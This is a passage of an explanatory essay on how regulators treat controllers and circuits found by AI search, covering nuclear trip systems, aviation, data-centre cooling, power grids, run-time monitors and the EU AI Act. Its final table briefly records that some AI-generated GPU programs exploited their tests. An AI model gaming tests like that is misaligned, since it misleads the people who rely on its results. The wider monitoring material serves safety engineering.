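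The pilots have a good argument about investigations. After an accident, someone has to find out why the aircraft behaved as it did and change the design to prevent a recurrence. An investigator could find the line responsible in the readable stall routine in an afternoon. If the network were at fault, the investigator could reproduce the bad output, but might have no better remedy than to retrain the network and hope the new version has no new faults.

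EASA's answer is to restrict AI use without demanding complete transparency. It told Halldale that it would initially limit how critical AI systems can be and would not allow them to learn in service. It also wants explanations to suit the situation. According to the blog post, proposed Issue 03 separates what a pilot needs to know during a flight from the technical detail that engineers and accident investigators need. This partly meets the pilots' objection, but even a complete technical record of 13,300 numbers is not an explanation.

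A routine proven equivalent to traced code would satisfy the ECA's demand for equal standards, because it would meet the same standard as ordinary compiled software even if nobody could follow its instructions. Meeting the demand is much harder for the network, which has no traced version to compare with.

The ECA's position on authority is hard to reconcile with existing aircraft. Airbus airliners have limited the angle of attack since 1988, and pilots cannot override the limit in normal operation. Engineers wrote the rules for this limit by hand. A learned routine doing the same job would arguably belong in EASA's category 3B, which covers AI whose actions humans cannot override. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects to approve the first such systems in 2050. If a search instead produced the three readable lines, and engineers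 found a good reason for the last two, they could apply for certification under DO-178C now.

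## Reactor protection systems and the nuclear regulators' position on AI

A reactor protection system monitors measurements such as coolant pressure and shuts the reactor down, or "trips" it, when one of them crosses a limit. Nuclear regulators first had to judge large programs in this role in the late 1980s and early 1990s, at Darlington in Canada and Sizewell B in Britain, where the software was very hard to verify and they had to decide how far to trust it. People had written both programs, but a search-discovered design would raise much the same problem.

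### Darlington's shutdown computers

The Darlington station in Ontario has two independent shutdown systems, each with three channels. Engineers designed the two systems differently so that one mistake would be less likely to disable both. They were the first shutdown systems in Canada to make the decision to trip entirely in software. Kelly, who worked on verifying them, reports in *Parnas Tables* that the code had 7,000 lines of FORTRAN and 13,000 lines of Pascal.

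In 1987 Canada's nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board (AECB), objected that the software was not properly engineered. It had passed extensive tests, but many of its design documents did not exist. In *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*, Asmis, a former director at the regulator, calls software testing "purely anecdotal" and explains why the tests weren't enough. Engineers test a containment building at 1.15 times its design pressure and can then expect it to hold at every lower pressure. Software has no such continuity, so correct results for two similar inputs guarantee nothing about the inputs between them.

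On the advice of the computer scientist David Parnas, the AECB required a formal inspection of all the code.

1. One team wrote the required behaviour as tables, with an output for each combination of conditions.
2. Another team worked through the code and wrote a table for each subprogram, replacing every intermediate variable so that the outputs depended only on the inputs.
3. An independent team compared the two sets of tables and analysed every difference.
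4. The teams presented the results to the regulator at a meeting run by an independent consultant.

For example, a routine might use a loop and several temporary variables to count low pressure readings from three sensors. Its table would leave out these steps and record only what the code does, in two rows: with fewer than two low readings, do nothing, and with two or three, trip the reactor.

The teams did nearly all of this by hand. One routine had 34 executable lines, but its tables would have taken about 21 pages. The complete set filled 24 thick binders. Kelly estimates that the work cost about $18 million, equivalent to 60 people working 60-hour weeks for a year at $100 an hour, and that total spending exceeded $30 million. The utility, Ontario Hydro, agreed reluctantly. Interest on the station's debt was about $1.8 million a day, so a long dispute would have cost more than the inspection.

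The AECB licensed the station provisionally in 1990. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, report that the licence allowed no changes to the shutdown software and that Ontario Hydro had to redesign it within a set number of years. The regulator was satisfied that the code was safe, but was concerned that any later change might require repeating the whole inspection.

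Kelly doubts that the money made the reactor safer. He notes that the inspection did not cover the compiler, the timing or the details of computer arithmetic. MTU had to fill much the same gaps around CompCert's proof for its emergency generators. Wassyng and colleagues are more positive, mainly because of what Ontario Hydro learned. For the redesign, engineers wrote mathematical requirements first, then checked the design against them and the code against the design. Lawford and Wassyng describe custom tools that turned the design check into theorems for PVS, a proof assistant. Engineers also proved some results for a range of values, so they could later change a constant within that range without a new proof.

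Like Darlington's first software, a search-discovered controller could reach a regulator finished and tested but without a record of why it was built that way. The AECB accepted Darlington's software once it had evidence of what the program did. But the ban on changes would be a serious problem for search, because a new run can produce a completely different program that the old inspection doesn't cover. If a computer could repeat the comparison automatically, as an equivalence checker does, the regulator would have much less reason for such a ban.

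### Sizewell B's protection system

Sizewell B, which began generating in 1995, has a computer-based primary protection system with about 100,000 lines of code, roughly five times as many as Darlington's system. Analysts compared the code with its specification using MALPAS, a tool that works out mathematically what each path through a program does. Engineers also checked that the machine code stored in the system's memory chips matched the source code, an early form of translation validation, and tested the system on simulated reactor faults.

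The original target for Sizewell B's computer-based primary protection system was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, the limit in British guidance. The final safety case needed only one in 1,000. That was acceptable partly because the plant has a secondary protection system, built from magnetic logic instead of computers, which covers the more frequent kinds of fault. If the secondary system failed once in 10,000 demands, independently of the primary one, both would fail once in 10 million demands.

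The regulator therefore allowed a human-written program that was too large to verify completely, but restricted its role by limiting how much the station's safety could depend on it.

### Simplicity and common-cause failure

In 2024 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It starts from existing engineering principles, including using the simplest technology that will do the job, because engineers can then analyse how it might fail. The paper notes that reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits they rely on and readily see when one is not working as expected. They could still notice a malfunction in a search-discovered circuit if its function were simple, but they couldn't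 trace the fault from gate to gate.

Another principle is to guard against common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several protections at once. Extra copies of a system protect against random breakdowns but not design mistakes, which every copy shares. Suppose each of two identical computers breaks down randomly on one demand in 1,000, and a shared design fault stops both on one demand in 10,000. Both will break down randomly on only about one demand in a million, so nearly all the risk comes from the shared fault, and adding a third identical computer would barely reduce the risk.

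Nuclear engineers use diversity, meaning different kinds of equipment that do the same job. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs can still share faults, and designs from separate searches could too. Two searches might produce circuits that look nothing alike, but if the evaluator never simulated a jammed sensor, both circuits could fail when a sensor jams. A conventional backup with separately written requirements would give much better protection.

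### Nuclear standards and Britain's two-part case

International standards sort a plant's functions into three categories by their importance to safety. Category A contains the most important, including reactor trips.

| Category | Standard for software | Standard for programmable chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | IEC 60880 | IEC 62566 |
| B and C | IEC 62138 | IEC 62566-2 |

Adrian Thompson's tone discriminator ran on an FPGA, a type of programmable chip. Engineers following IEC 62566 normally use synchronous logic, in which a clock controls every change of state. Thompson's circuit had no clock, so it would probably fail a design review before any temperature testing.

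These standards also cover development tools. CNSC, ONR and NRC list three factors that affect a tool's classification: whether it can introduce a fault, whether it can miss an existing one, and whether engineers can verify its output by other means. Aviation's tool qualification rules use nearly the same factors.

Britain also requires a two-part safety case for computer-based safety systems. The first part, production excellence, means showing that developers did every stage well, from the initial specification to the commissioned system, usually by following accepted standards. The second, independent confidence-building measures, is a separate, thorough assessment of whether the finished system is fit for purpose.

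For a search-discovered circuit, the case for production excellence would have to rely mainly on the specification and the developers' own verification, because the record of the search explains little. An equivalence proof by another team, using a different solver, would be a strong confidence-building measure. But developers could not count the same proof towards both production excellence and confidence building, because the second is meant to catch mistakes in the first.

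### The three regulators' four regions

The joint paper sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has.

| | People can check the output before it takes effect | Little or no time for people to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Region one | Region two |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | Region three, such as help with designing or maintaining safety systems | Region four, such as "AI-optimised control and protection algorithms" |

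AI is hardest to justify in region four, where it must either work properly or have more robust equipment around it to limit the harm when it fails. Even in the low-consequence regions, AI can affect safety indirectly. For example, an AI system might recommend less maintenance on a turbine, which could then trip more often and put extra demands on the reactor's protection system.

It isn't clear which region covers a protection circuit found by search. Regions three and four differ in whether anyone can check the AI's output in time. If the AI runs only during design, its output is the circuit itself, and engineers can spend months checking it before installation. By that test, the search belongs in region three with other design aids, although the words "AI-optimised" seem to put it in region four. Region four better fits a learned controller that chooses actions while the reactor is running,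 or an algorithm that an AI retunes in service.

The regulators also write that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component", so the system's integrity may have to come from the equipment around it. This seems too strong for components that never change and have a clear test of success. About 3,000 realistic, failure-free demands would support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands for any such component, even if nobody understood how it worked. But it is hard to obtain realistic demands and decide what counts as a failure, and for many AI systems nobody can do either well. The problem is not unique to AI, since Kelly lists the lack of a way to quantify software reliability among the problems behind the Darlington dispute.

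### Why Adelard thinks AI components fall short

ONR commissioned a more detailed study from Adelard, a British safety consultancy. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) concludes that an AI component cannot currently achieve the same reliability as conventional software. Its main reasons concern machine learning.

Developers usually cannot write a complete specification. For a system that finds people in pictures, for example, they cannot state the right answer for every possible picture. The training data therefore serve as the specification, and may not match what the developers meant.

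Engineers also cannot trace how the design's behaviour follows from its purpose. To fix an error, they have to change the data or the model and retrain, which can alter the results for unrelated inputs. Adelard therefore expects a complete retest after any such change.

Tests provide less evidence about a learned model than about conventional software, because the model's output can change abruptly between similar inputs. Engineers test conventional software mainly at boundary values, such as pressures just above and below a limit, and can usually predict what happens elsewhere. A learned model may fail far from any known boundary. In many applications a person also has to judge each answer, so running millions of tests is impractical. Some models produce a confidence score with each answer, but Adelard advises against relying on those scores in operation.

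This weakens both parts of the British safety case, because developers have few settled practices to follow and independent assessors can often do little more than test the model as a black box.

### When a less reliable component can still reduce risk

British law requires operators to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Operators must take a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The test applies to the risk of the whole activity, so an operator may be able to justify an unreliable component if it makes the plant safer overall.

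Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) gives the example of an AI trip function backed up by a conventional system. Suppose a plant has one event a year that needs the conventional system, which fails on one demand in 10,000. Engineers add an AI detector that recognises 90% of these events early enough to shut the reactor down first. The conventional system then has to act only once in ten years, so the expected rate of failures falls by 90%, from one in 10,000 years to one in 100,000.

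False alarms could cancel the benefit. For example, the detector could also cause nine unnecessary shutdowns a year, one in ten of which disturbs the plant enough to need the conventional system. That would add 0.9 demands a year to the remaining 0.1, returning the risk to its original level. Engineers would also have to show that the AI cannot interfere with the conventional system, as the calculation assumes.

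Adelard describes three ways to justify an AI component. The system may tolerate any output the component can produce, other equipment or people may prevent harm when the component fails, or the component may remove more risk than it adds. Even if the system tolerates every output, the operator still has to show that the AI does something useful, because a random number generator connected to a valve would also be harmless if every valve position were safe. Small benefits are unlikely to justify an AI component that brings significant new hazards.

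### Do these reasons apply to a circuit found by search?

Suppose a search produces a circuit that receives four pressure readings of 12 bits each and must trip the reactor if at least two are below a fixed limit. This requirement specifies the right output for every input. There are 2^48 possible inputs, or about 280 trillion, so a computer testing a billion a second could try them all in 78 hours, and an equivalence checker would probably need only seconds.

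| Adelard's concern | Learned model that inspects images | Search-found trip circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No complete specification | Applies | Does not apply to its logic |
| Purpose cannot be traced into the design | Applies | Applies to individual gates, but the whole circuit traces to its requirement |
| Tests leave gaps | Applies | Does not apply to its logic, because a test or proof can cover every input |
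| A correction can change unrelated behaviour | Applies | Applies to a new search, but engineers can repeat the check |
| Few settled development practices | Applies | Applies to the search, but much less to the checking |

Adelard argues that if engineers could work out the right output for every input, they could probably do the job without AI. That is true of the trip circuit, which any competent engineer could design. But engineers could still use search to find a smaller or faster version of a function they already know how to specify, as Nvidia did with its adders.

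Engineers would still have to consider broken wires, late signals and failed gates, and they would need a good reason to use the circuit. Reactor protection systems are rarely short of chip space, and saving a few nanoseconds makes no difference when a shutdown takes a second or more. Under the simplicity principle, a regulator could reasonably ask why the operator did not use the ordinary circuit. Although the search-found circuit can be verified, the case against it is that it offers little benefit.

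As in flight control, the benefit could be much larger if the search were for better behaviour, which here means a better rule for when to trip the reactor. Engineers might run the search on thousands of simulated accidents and harmless disturbances, looking for a formula that trips the reactor sooner in the accidents and less often in the disturbances. The formula might be short and readable, but its specification would be incomplete, because nobody could state in advance the right decision for every combination of readings.

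Adelard's concerns would apply to much of this search. The study counts simulated environments used with genetic algorithms as training data, so engineers would have to justify which accidents and sensor failures they included. As with the stall routine, they might find a physical explanation for a short formula. Otherwise, they would be relying on the simulator to represent accidents that have never happened.

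A strict ban on AI-written designs would also be hard to enforce. Adelard expects commercial products to contain more and more code written by language models, and a plant operator may not know which parts a model wrote. The route map advises checking AI-generated software and hardware designs because unchecked errors could have a significant effect on the plant.

### The 2026 sandbox

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a seven-month project in which regulators and nuclear companies that wanted to use AI discussed how they might show that two proposed uses were safe. Both relied on models that were trained on labelled examples and then frozen.

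One system would examine X-ray images of welds. The AI would clear the good ones and pass those with serious defects to a human radiographer, who would review only a sample of the cleared images. The target, already the industry standard, is to detect at least 90% of the defects that need action, with 95% confidence. This is one way to quantify an AI component's failure probability. Finding 29 out of 29 representative defects would meet the target. Obtaining the examples may be harder, because good manufacturing produces few defects.

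The other use concerned radioactive waste. In one proposal, AI would pick out certain items from mixed waste, and a conventional gamma-ray detector would then check them. ONR reports that the existing manual process puts no items in the wrong category, while the AI's current detection performance is about 80%. As described, the detector checks only the items the AI picks out, so it would catch false alarms but not missed items. The operators would need another safeguard to match the existing record. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority estimates that automatic sorting could save more than £400 million.

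The project found no fundamental reason why either use of AI would be incompatible with British regulation. It also found that incomplete requirements leave a risk assessment without a clear reference point, which makes failures harder to identify. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says the report is not a formal regulatory position. Neither use involved reactor protection or a design found by search. Other steps in the process would also catch some of the AI's mistakes.

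ONR credits British law, which mostly sets goals and lets operators choose how to meet them. ONR was assessing its own system, but its argument is reasonable. An operator can propose an equivalence proof for a search-discovered circuit without waiting for a standard that mentions search. But the operator cannot be sure in advance how much evidence will be enough.

The consultancy Adelard recommends introducing AI in stages, beginning with systems that have little effect on safety, such as tools that predict when equipment needs maintenance, followed by systems that conventional equipment can keep within safe limits. In March 2026, Adelard judged that the industry was still early in the first phase of its research programme. It expects the first low-integrity uses to be accepted in the second phase, one to five years ahead.

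### The American position

The NRC's strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 sets general aims, including building staff expertise in AI and ensuring that AI is used safely at the sites the agency regulates. The joint paper with Britain and Canada is more specific, but it states that it is neither a requirement nor guidance. Each country will make its own decisions, and one regulator's approval does not bind the others.

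American applicants therefore still have to work mainly with rules written for conventional equipment, such as the federal licensing regulations in 10 CFR Part 50 and the IEEE standards for digital safety systems. CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest starting with such standards, then identifying where AI creates gaps and how to deal with them.

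## Search-tuned controllers in data centres, power grids and industrial plant

Controllers in data centres, power grids and factories act all day, unlike reactor protection systems, which rarely have to act. Small improvements to these controllers can save a lot of money, so there is more reason to use search to design them. Some of the resulting designs control equipment directly, and others only recommend actions to human operators.

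### Google's scheduling rule

Google's data centres use a scheduler called Borg to decide which machine should take each incoming job. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are still free, no new job can use them. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing machines by scoring each candidate in a simulator that replayed past workloads, and the winning rule amounts to three lines of code.

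```
cpu = cpu_needed / cpu_free
mem = mem_needed / mem_free
score = -(cpu + mem + mem/cpu + cpu/mem)
```

Borg favours the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 8 GB of memory. Machine A has 8 processors and 16 GB free, so the ratios of required to free resources are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 5 processors and 40 GB free, so the ratios are 0.8 and 0.2 and the score is −5.25. Borg would favour A, which would still have 4 processors and 8 GB for other jobs. Placing the job on B would leave one processor and 32 GB of mostly useless memory.

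An engineer can see why the rule works. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two add up to 2 when the job takes equal shares of the free processors and memory, and to more than 2 when the shares differ. The engineer can also see that the rule would divide by zero for a job that requested no memory, so another part of the system has to prevent that.

In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues reported that the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. They said readable code is easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

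The rule's limited role matters at least as much. Borg first excludes every machine that is unavailable or too small for the job, and the rule only ranks the rest. A bad ranking could therefore waste capacity but not send a job to a machine that cannot run it.

### Data-centre cooling

DeepMind's cooling controller has more power over physical equipment and is much harder to interpret. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that from 2016, neural networks recommended settings and Google's operators carried them out. The operators found this took too much effort and asked whether the system could make the changes itself. By 2018 it was doing so in several data centres.

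1. Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Its neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. It discards settings that break its safety constraints or whose effects it cannot predict confidently, then picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The data centre's own control system checks that choice against a separate set of constraints before applying it.

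When direct control began, the data centres used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than they had historically. Nine months later, with far more training data, the saving was around 30%. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports a 40% saving for the programme that began in 2016, but that is for total cooling energy.

A controller that keeps improving is harder to certify, because a test covers only the version tested. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, some more independent of the AI than others. The AI estimates its own uncertainty, so the same fault could affect both the estimate and the decision. The local check, the operators' override and the conventional backup control rules do not depend on the AI. DeepMind also restricted the controller to a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings.

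Some of what the controller learned was easy to explain afterwards. One operator was amazed that it had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Engineers could write a discovery like that as a conventional rule and certify the rule instead of the network.

### Power grids

Grid operators have to match supply to demand continuously while keeping voltages and the load on each line within limits. Finding the cheapest generator settings that do this is called the AC optimal power flow problem. In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had improved a neural network for this problem. The original network found solutions that satisfied all the constraints in 14% of cases, and the improved version did so in over 88%.

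A computer can check whether the neural network's proposed settings are feasible by putting them into the power-flow equations, and a conventional solver can handle the cases where the neural network fails, so it is fairly safe to use as a source of proposals. But a feasible solution could still be dangerous if the constraints left something out, such as the sudden loss of a line. Novikov and colleagues do not say that the neural network controls a live grid.

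Some modern industrial controllers already run small learned models to balance loads or maintain a known safe state, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries. Most of the guidance's other examples are systems that advise people, for instance by predicting when equipment will need maintenance.

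Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, argues that grids could benefit from much faster automatic control. He cites the blackout across Spain and Portugal in April 2025, which lasted about ten hours and caused at least eight deaths. He leads Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. He doubts that testing can make such control safe enough, because a heatwave, an overheated transformer and a drop in solar power can coincide in ways nobody tested. Fixing each failure can create new ones. For example, a rule that stops the AI from shutting down power plants when demand is high could block a necessary emergency shutdown.

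Dalrymple proposes that AI produce a controller together with a proof that it keeps quantities such as voltage within stated limits. A separate program would check the proof before anyone used the controller, and operators would then monitor whether the real grid still matched the proof's assumptions. CryptOpt similarly separates search from checking, but a model of weather, equipment and customers is much harder to get right than a model of a processor. He wrote that significant work remained before critical infrastructure could use the approach.

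| System | What it is | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule | A fixed formula found by search | Acts directly by ranking machines |
| DeepMind's first cooling system | Neural networks | Advises operators |
| DeepMind's later cooling system | Neural networks | Acts directly, subject to local checks |
| AlphaEvolve's power-flow work | A neural network improved by search | Proposes solutions |
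| Safeguarded AI | Planned controllers with proofs | Research |

### How a run-time monitor works

DeepMind's local checks and backup rules are a form of run-time monitoring. This arrangement pairs a complex controller with a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor switches control between them. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 applies the same idea to aircraft functions too complex to verify fully.

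1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor reads the sensors and works out whether the fallback could still keep the system safe if it had to take over at the next check.
3. If it could, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If it might not, the monitor switches to the fallback immediately.
5. The monitor returns control only when the system is well inside its limits, so that control does not flip back and forth.

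The monitor needs information only on how quickly things could go wrong and how long the fallback would take to stop them, so it can work without evaluating whether a command is a good one.

Suppose the air in a server room must stay at or below 32 °C. With the worst possible cooling settings, it warms by at most 0.5 °C a minute. The fallback needs 4 minutes to stop the rise, the monitor checks once a minute, and the sensor may be wrong by 0.3 °C. The temperature could therefore rise for 5 minutes after the last reading that seemed acceptable, so the monitor has to switch at

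32 − 0.5 × 5 − 0.3 = 29.2 °C.

The worst case looks like this, if the sensor always reads 0.3 °C too low.

| Time | True temperature | Reading | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 minutes | 29.4 °C | 29.1 °C | The complex controller stays in charge |
| 1 minute | 29.9 °C | 29.6 °C | The monitor switches to the fallback |
| 5 minutes | 31.9 °C | 31.6 °C | The temperature stops rising |

This argument works for any complex controller, including one that nobody can explain. But it assumes that the room warms by at most 0.5 °C a minute. If the room could warm by 0.8 °C a minute, it could reach 33.5 °C before the fallback stopped the rise. Engineers have to derive the maximum rate from the heat the servers produce and the worst settings the controller can choose. They can't rely only on how fast the room warms in normal operation, because a new controller may try settings that the old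 one never used.

The margin also prevents the complex controller from ever running the room between 29.2 and 32 °C. If the monitor checked only once every five minutes, as often as DeepMind's controller acts, it would have to switch at 27.2 °C. Checking every ten seconds would raise the threshold only to 29.6 °C, because most of the delay comes from the fallback. A fallback that took effect in one minute, with checks once a minute, would raise it to 30.7 °C.

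### Where a monitor fails

A data centre can return to conventional cooling or, at worst, shut down its servers. Some systems, such as power grids, have no comparable safe state. Operators cannot pause a grid while engineers investigate, and cutting off some customers to protect the rest of the network can put people in danger. The fallback for such a system has to be a complete controller that can take over in any condition, and it may be almost as hard to verify as the controller it replaces.

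If the monitor and the controller use the same sensor, one fault can defeat both. The allowance of 0.3 °C covers a slightly inaccurate thermometer, but not one that is stuck at 25 °C while the room overheats. The monitor needs its own sensors, preferably of a different type. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or what they can see and hear.

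Some limits cannot be measured directly. Dalrymple points out that grid operators do not know in detail how close they are to a blackout, so they keep extra power stations running. A monitor for a grid would have to use a model to estimate that margin. If the model were wrong, the monitor could allow a dangerous command or keep interrupting safe ones.

CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. If a monitor's fallback is an operator taking over by hand, that fallback will probably become less reliable the less often it is needed.

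### Control and protection in industrial plants

Many industrial plants already separate everyday control from protection. ISA (2024), a presentation from an International Society of Automation event, describes the usual arrangement for protection, called a safety instrumented system. For example, a sensor measures the pressure in a vessel, a dedicated safety controller checks whether it is too high, and if so, a valve shuts off the supply. A separate, ordinary controller keeps the pressure near its target. Engineers choose the safety system's safety integrity level (SIL) by analysing the plant's hazards.

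A search-tuned controller could replace the ordinary one without changing the protection. Under IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, engineers may not assume that even an ordinary controller fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), unless they build it to the safety standards. If the controller fails at that rate and the protection fails on one demand in 1,000, the vessel would exceed its limit about once in 11,000 years.

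That calculation can be wrong if the new controller relies on the protection system more often. Plants are often most efficient close to their limits, so a search that rewards efficiency may push them there. If the protection had to act once a month, the vessel would exceed its limit about once in 83 years. Engineers can detect this problem without waiting for a rare accident, by counting how often the protection acts over a few months of operation. Penalising near misses in the evaluator, or restricting the operating range as DeepMind did, would reduce the problem.

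### IEC 61508 and AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general industrial safety standard, lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of software design techniques. It makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 to SIL 4. Developers can still use it at those higher levels if they explain why and get the assessor's agreement. The entry covers only systems that use AI to deal with faults while they are running, although *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, treats it as guidance on AI in general. The IEC has been working on a third edition, so developers need to check which edition applies to their project.

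The table does not restrict the use of AI to search for a conventional program. The standard's rules on tools are more relevant. Any tool whose output can end up in the running program belongs to class T3, so developers need evidence that it works as specified, or effective measures to control the faults it could introduce. For a search driven by a language model, engineers would have to rely on checking the output, as in aviation.

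*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) sorts AI technology into three classes.

| Class | Can developers show that it is safe? |
| --- | --- |
| I | Yes, by following existing functional safety standards |
| II | Not with existing standards alone, but additional methods can fill the gaps |
| III | No known set of methods is sufficient |

It separately grades how a project uses the AI. Level A covers AI inside a safety-related system, and level B covers AI used only during development. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but could affect it indirectly. At level D, the AI is separated well enough that it cannot affect the safety function. Using AlphaEvolve to write a fixed formula for a safety controller would be level B. A learned cooling controller could move from level C to level D if engineers showed that it could not interfere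 with the safety function.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to include requirements.

### Guidance from CISA and its partners

CISA's guidance of December 2025 is also voluntary. It advises operators to consider established technology before AI, test new systems away from live equipment, and set thresholds at which control returns to a non-AI system. It also advises them to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and says that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

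It is difficult to have a person approve or carry out every control action. Google's operators asked for automatic cooling because carrying out each recommendation took too much work, and nobody can approve a grid command that has to take effect in milliseconds. CISA partly recognises this by recommending safety thresholds and alternative sensors where AI updates control logic. For fast systems, an automatic monitor is probably a better safeguard than a person, who would not have time to assess each command.

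The guidance focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents, but operators may also apply it to "other logic-based automation". That could include a fixed formula found by search, while an agent that kept rewriting the formula in service would clearly fall within the main scope.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, but the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) stress that it covers only systems that meet its definition of AI. That definition, quoted in Hogan Lovells' *What is an AI system?*, requires that a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule only evaluates a formula, so it seems not to be AI, regardless of what found it.

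The law leaves some room for the opposite view. Its preamble discusses rules "defined solely by natural persons", and a formula found by search was not defined by people alone. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) finds that the guidelines repeat and magnify the preamble's contradictions about such rules. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from an Irish civil liberties group, objects that the guidelines exclude systems for improving mathematical optimisation while accepting that an AI system's goal may be to optimise a cost function. If a court took the broad view, the Act could cover a formula found by search but not the same formula written by an engineer, which would be a limit based on origin, though apparently an unintended one.

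Under European Union law, an AI system in critical infrastructure counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component in the operation of digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. It also delayed the obligations for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

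The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples of what it would include.

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
| --- | --- |
| Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting the load on a network |
| Measuring pressure in a drinking-water system | Predicting maintenance on a gas pipeline |
| Adjusting traffic lights to match traffic | Analysing traffic without changing the lights |
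| Detecting anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown | Detecting grid anomalies for an operator to check |

The last row is hard to reconcile, since an operator could check an anomaly before deciding whether to shut something down. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems were still in draft when it gave these examples, so the boundary of what counts as high-risk may change.

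Whether a cooling controller is high-risk under the Act would probably depend on its safeguards. Its purpose is to save energy, which counts as optimisation. If an independent system would prevent harm when the controller failed, the controller would probably not be high-risk. Without that protection, a failure might endanger people, and the controller could be high-risk. The Act therefore gives operators a legal reason, as well as an engineering one, to install a good monitor.

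When developers do not train a model, the amended Act's data-quality rules apply only to the testing data. An evolutionary search may involve no training, so the rules could leave out the simulated workloads that guide it, even though these shape the result much as training data would.

### Designs with no AI when they run

Suppose AlphaEvolve finds a three-line formula for controlling pressure in a gas plant. Engineers freeze the formula and install it in an ordinary industrial controller that runs no AI.

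| Rule | Status | Does it reach the formula? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IEC 61508 | A standard that regulators or contracts may require | Yes, if the formula performs a safety function |
| TR 5469 | Guidance | Yes, as AI used to develop a safety-related system |
| CISA's guidance | Voluntary | Operators may choose to apply it |
| EU AI Act | Law | Probably not, but the definition is unclear |

If the formula decides when to shut off the gas, IEC 61508 requires the same evidence as for a formula written by an engineer. If it only keeps the pressure near its target, none of the four clearly requires the operator to verify it. Safety then depends on the separate shutdown system, and the operator has to check that the new formula does not trigger that system more often than its designers assumed.

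## Four possible rules, tested against the cases

The rules for the gas-plant formula depend mainly on the job it does and hardly at all on where it came from. Comparing the earlier designs helps show whether origin should matter more.

| Design | Kind | Specification | Strongest evidence | Role | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thompson's tone discriminator | Analogue circuit | Silent on temperature | Bench tests from about 26 to 36 °C | Experiment | Failed outside that range |
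| ST5 antenna | Bent wire | Complete, in numbers | Chamber measurements | Satellite radio | Flew in 2006 |
| Princeton radio chips | Metal patterns, amplifiers | Complete for the metal | Measurements of finished chips | Prototypes | Record performance |
| Google's TPU circuit | Digital logic | Complete | Verification by unpublished methods | AI chips | Integrated into a TPU |
| Nvidia's adders | Digital logic | Complete | A search confined to correct designs | Graphics processors | In production |
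| CryptOpt's routines | Machine code | Complete except for timing | Machine-checked proof | Cryptography | Prototype |
| AlphaDev's sorting code | Machine code | Complete | Tests of every ordering of three numbers | C++ library | In wide use |
| Sakana's GPU programs | GPU code | Flawed for some tasks | Tests that some programs exploited | Research | Speed claims revised |
| ACAS X | Lookup table | Costs tuned over nine rounds | Simulation and flight tests | Last defence against collision | Approved standard |
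| ACAS Xu networks | Neural networks | Ten properties | Proofs about single decisions | Research | Later analysis found collisions |
| Google's scheduling rule | Three-line formula | A simulator's score | Tests on fresh workloads | Ranks machines that already qualify | In service |
| DeepMind's cooling controller | Neural networks | Energy use and safety limits | Operation behind separate checks | Controls equipment | Used in several data centres |

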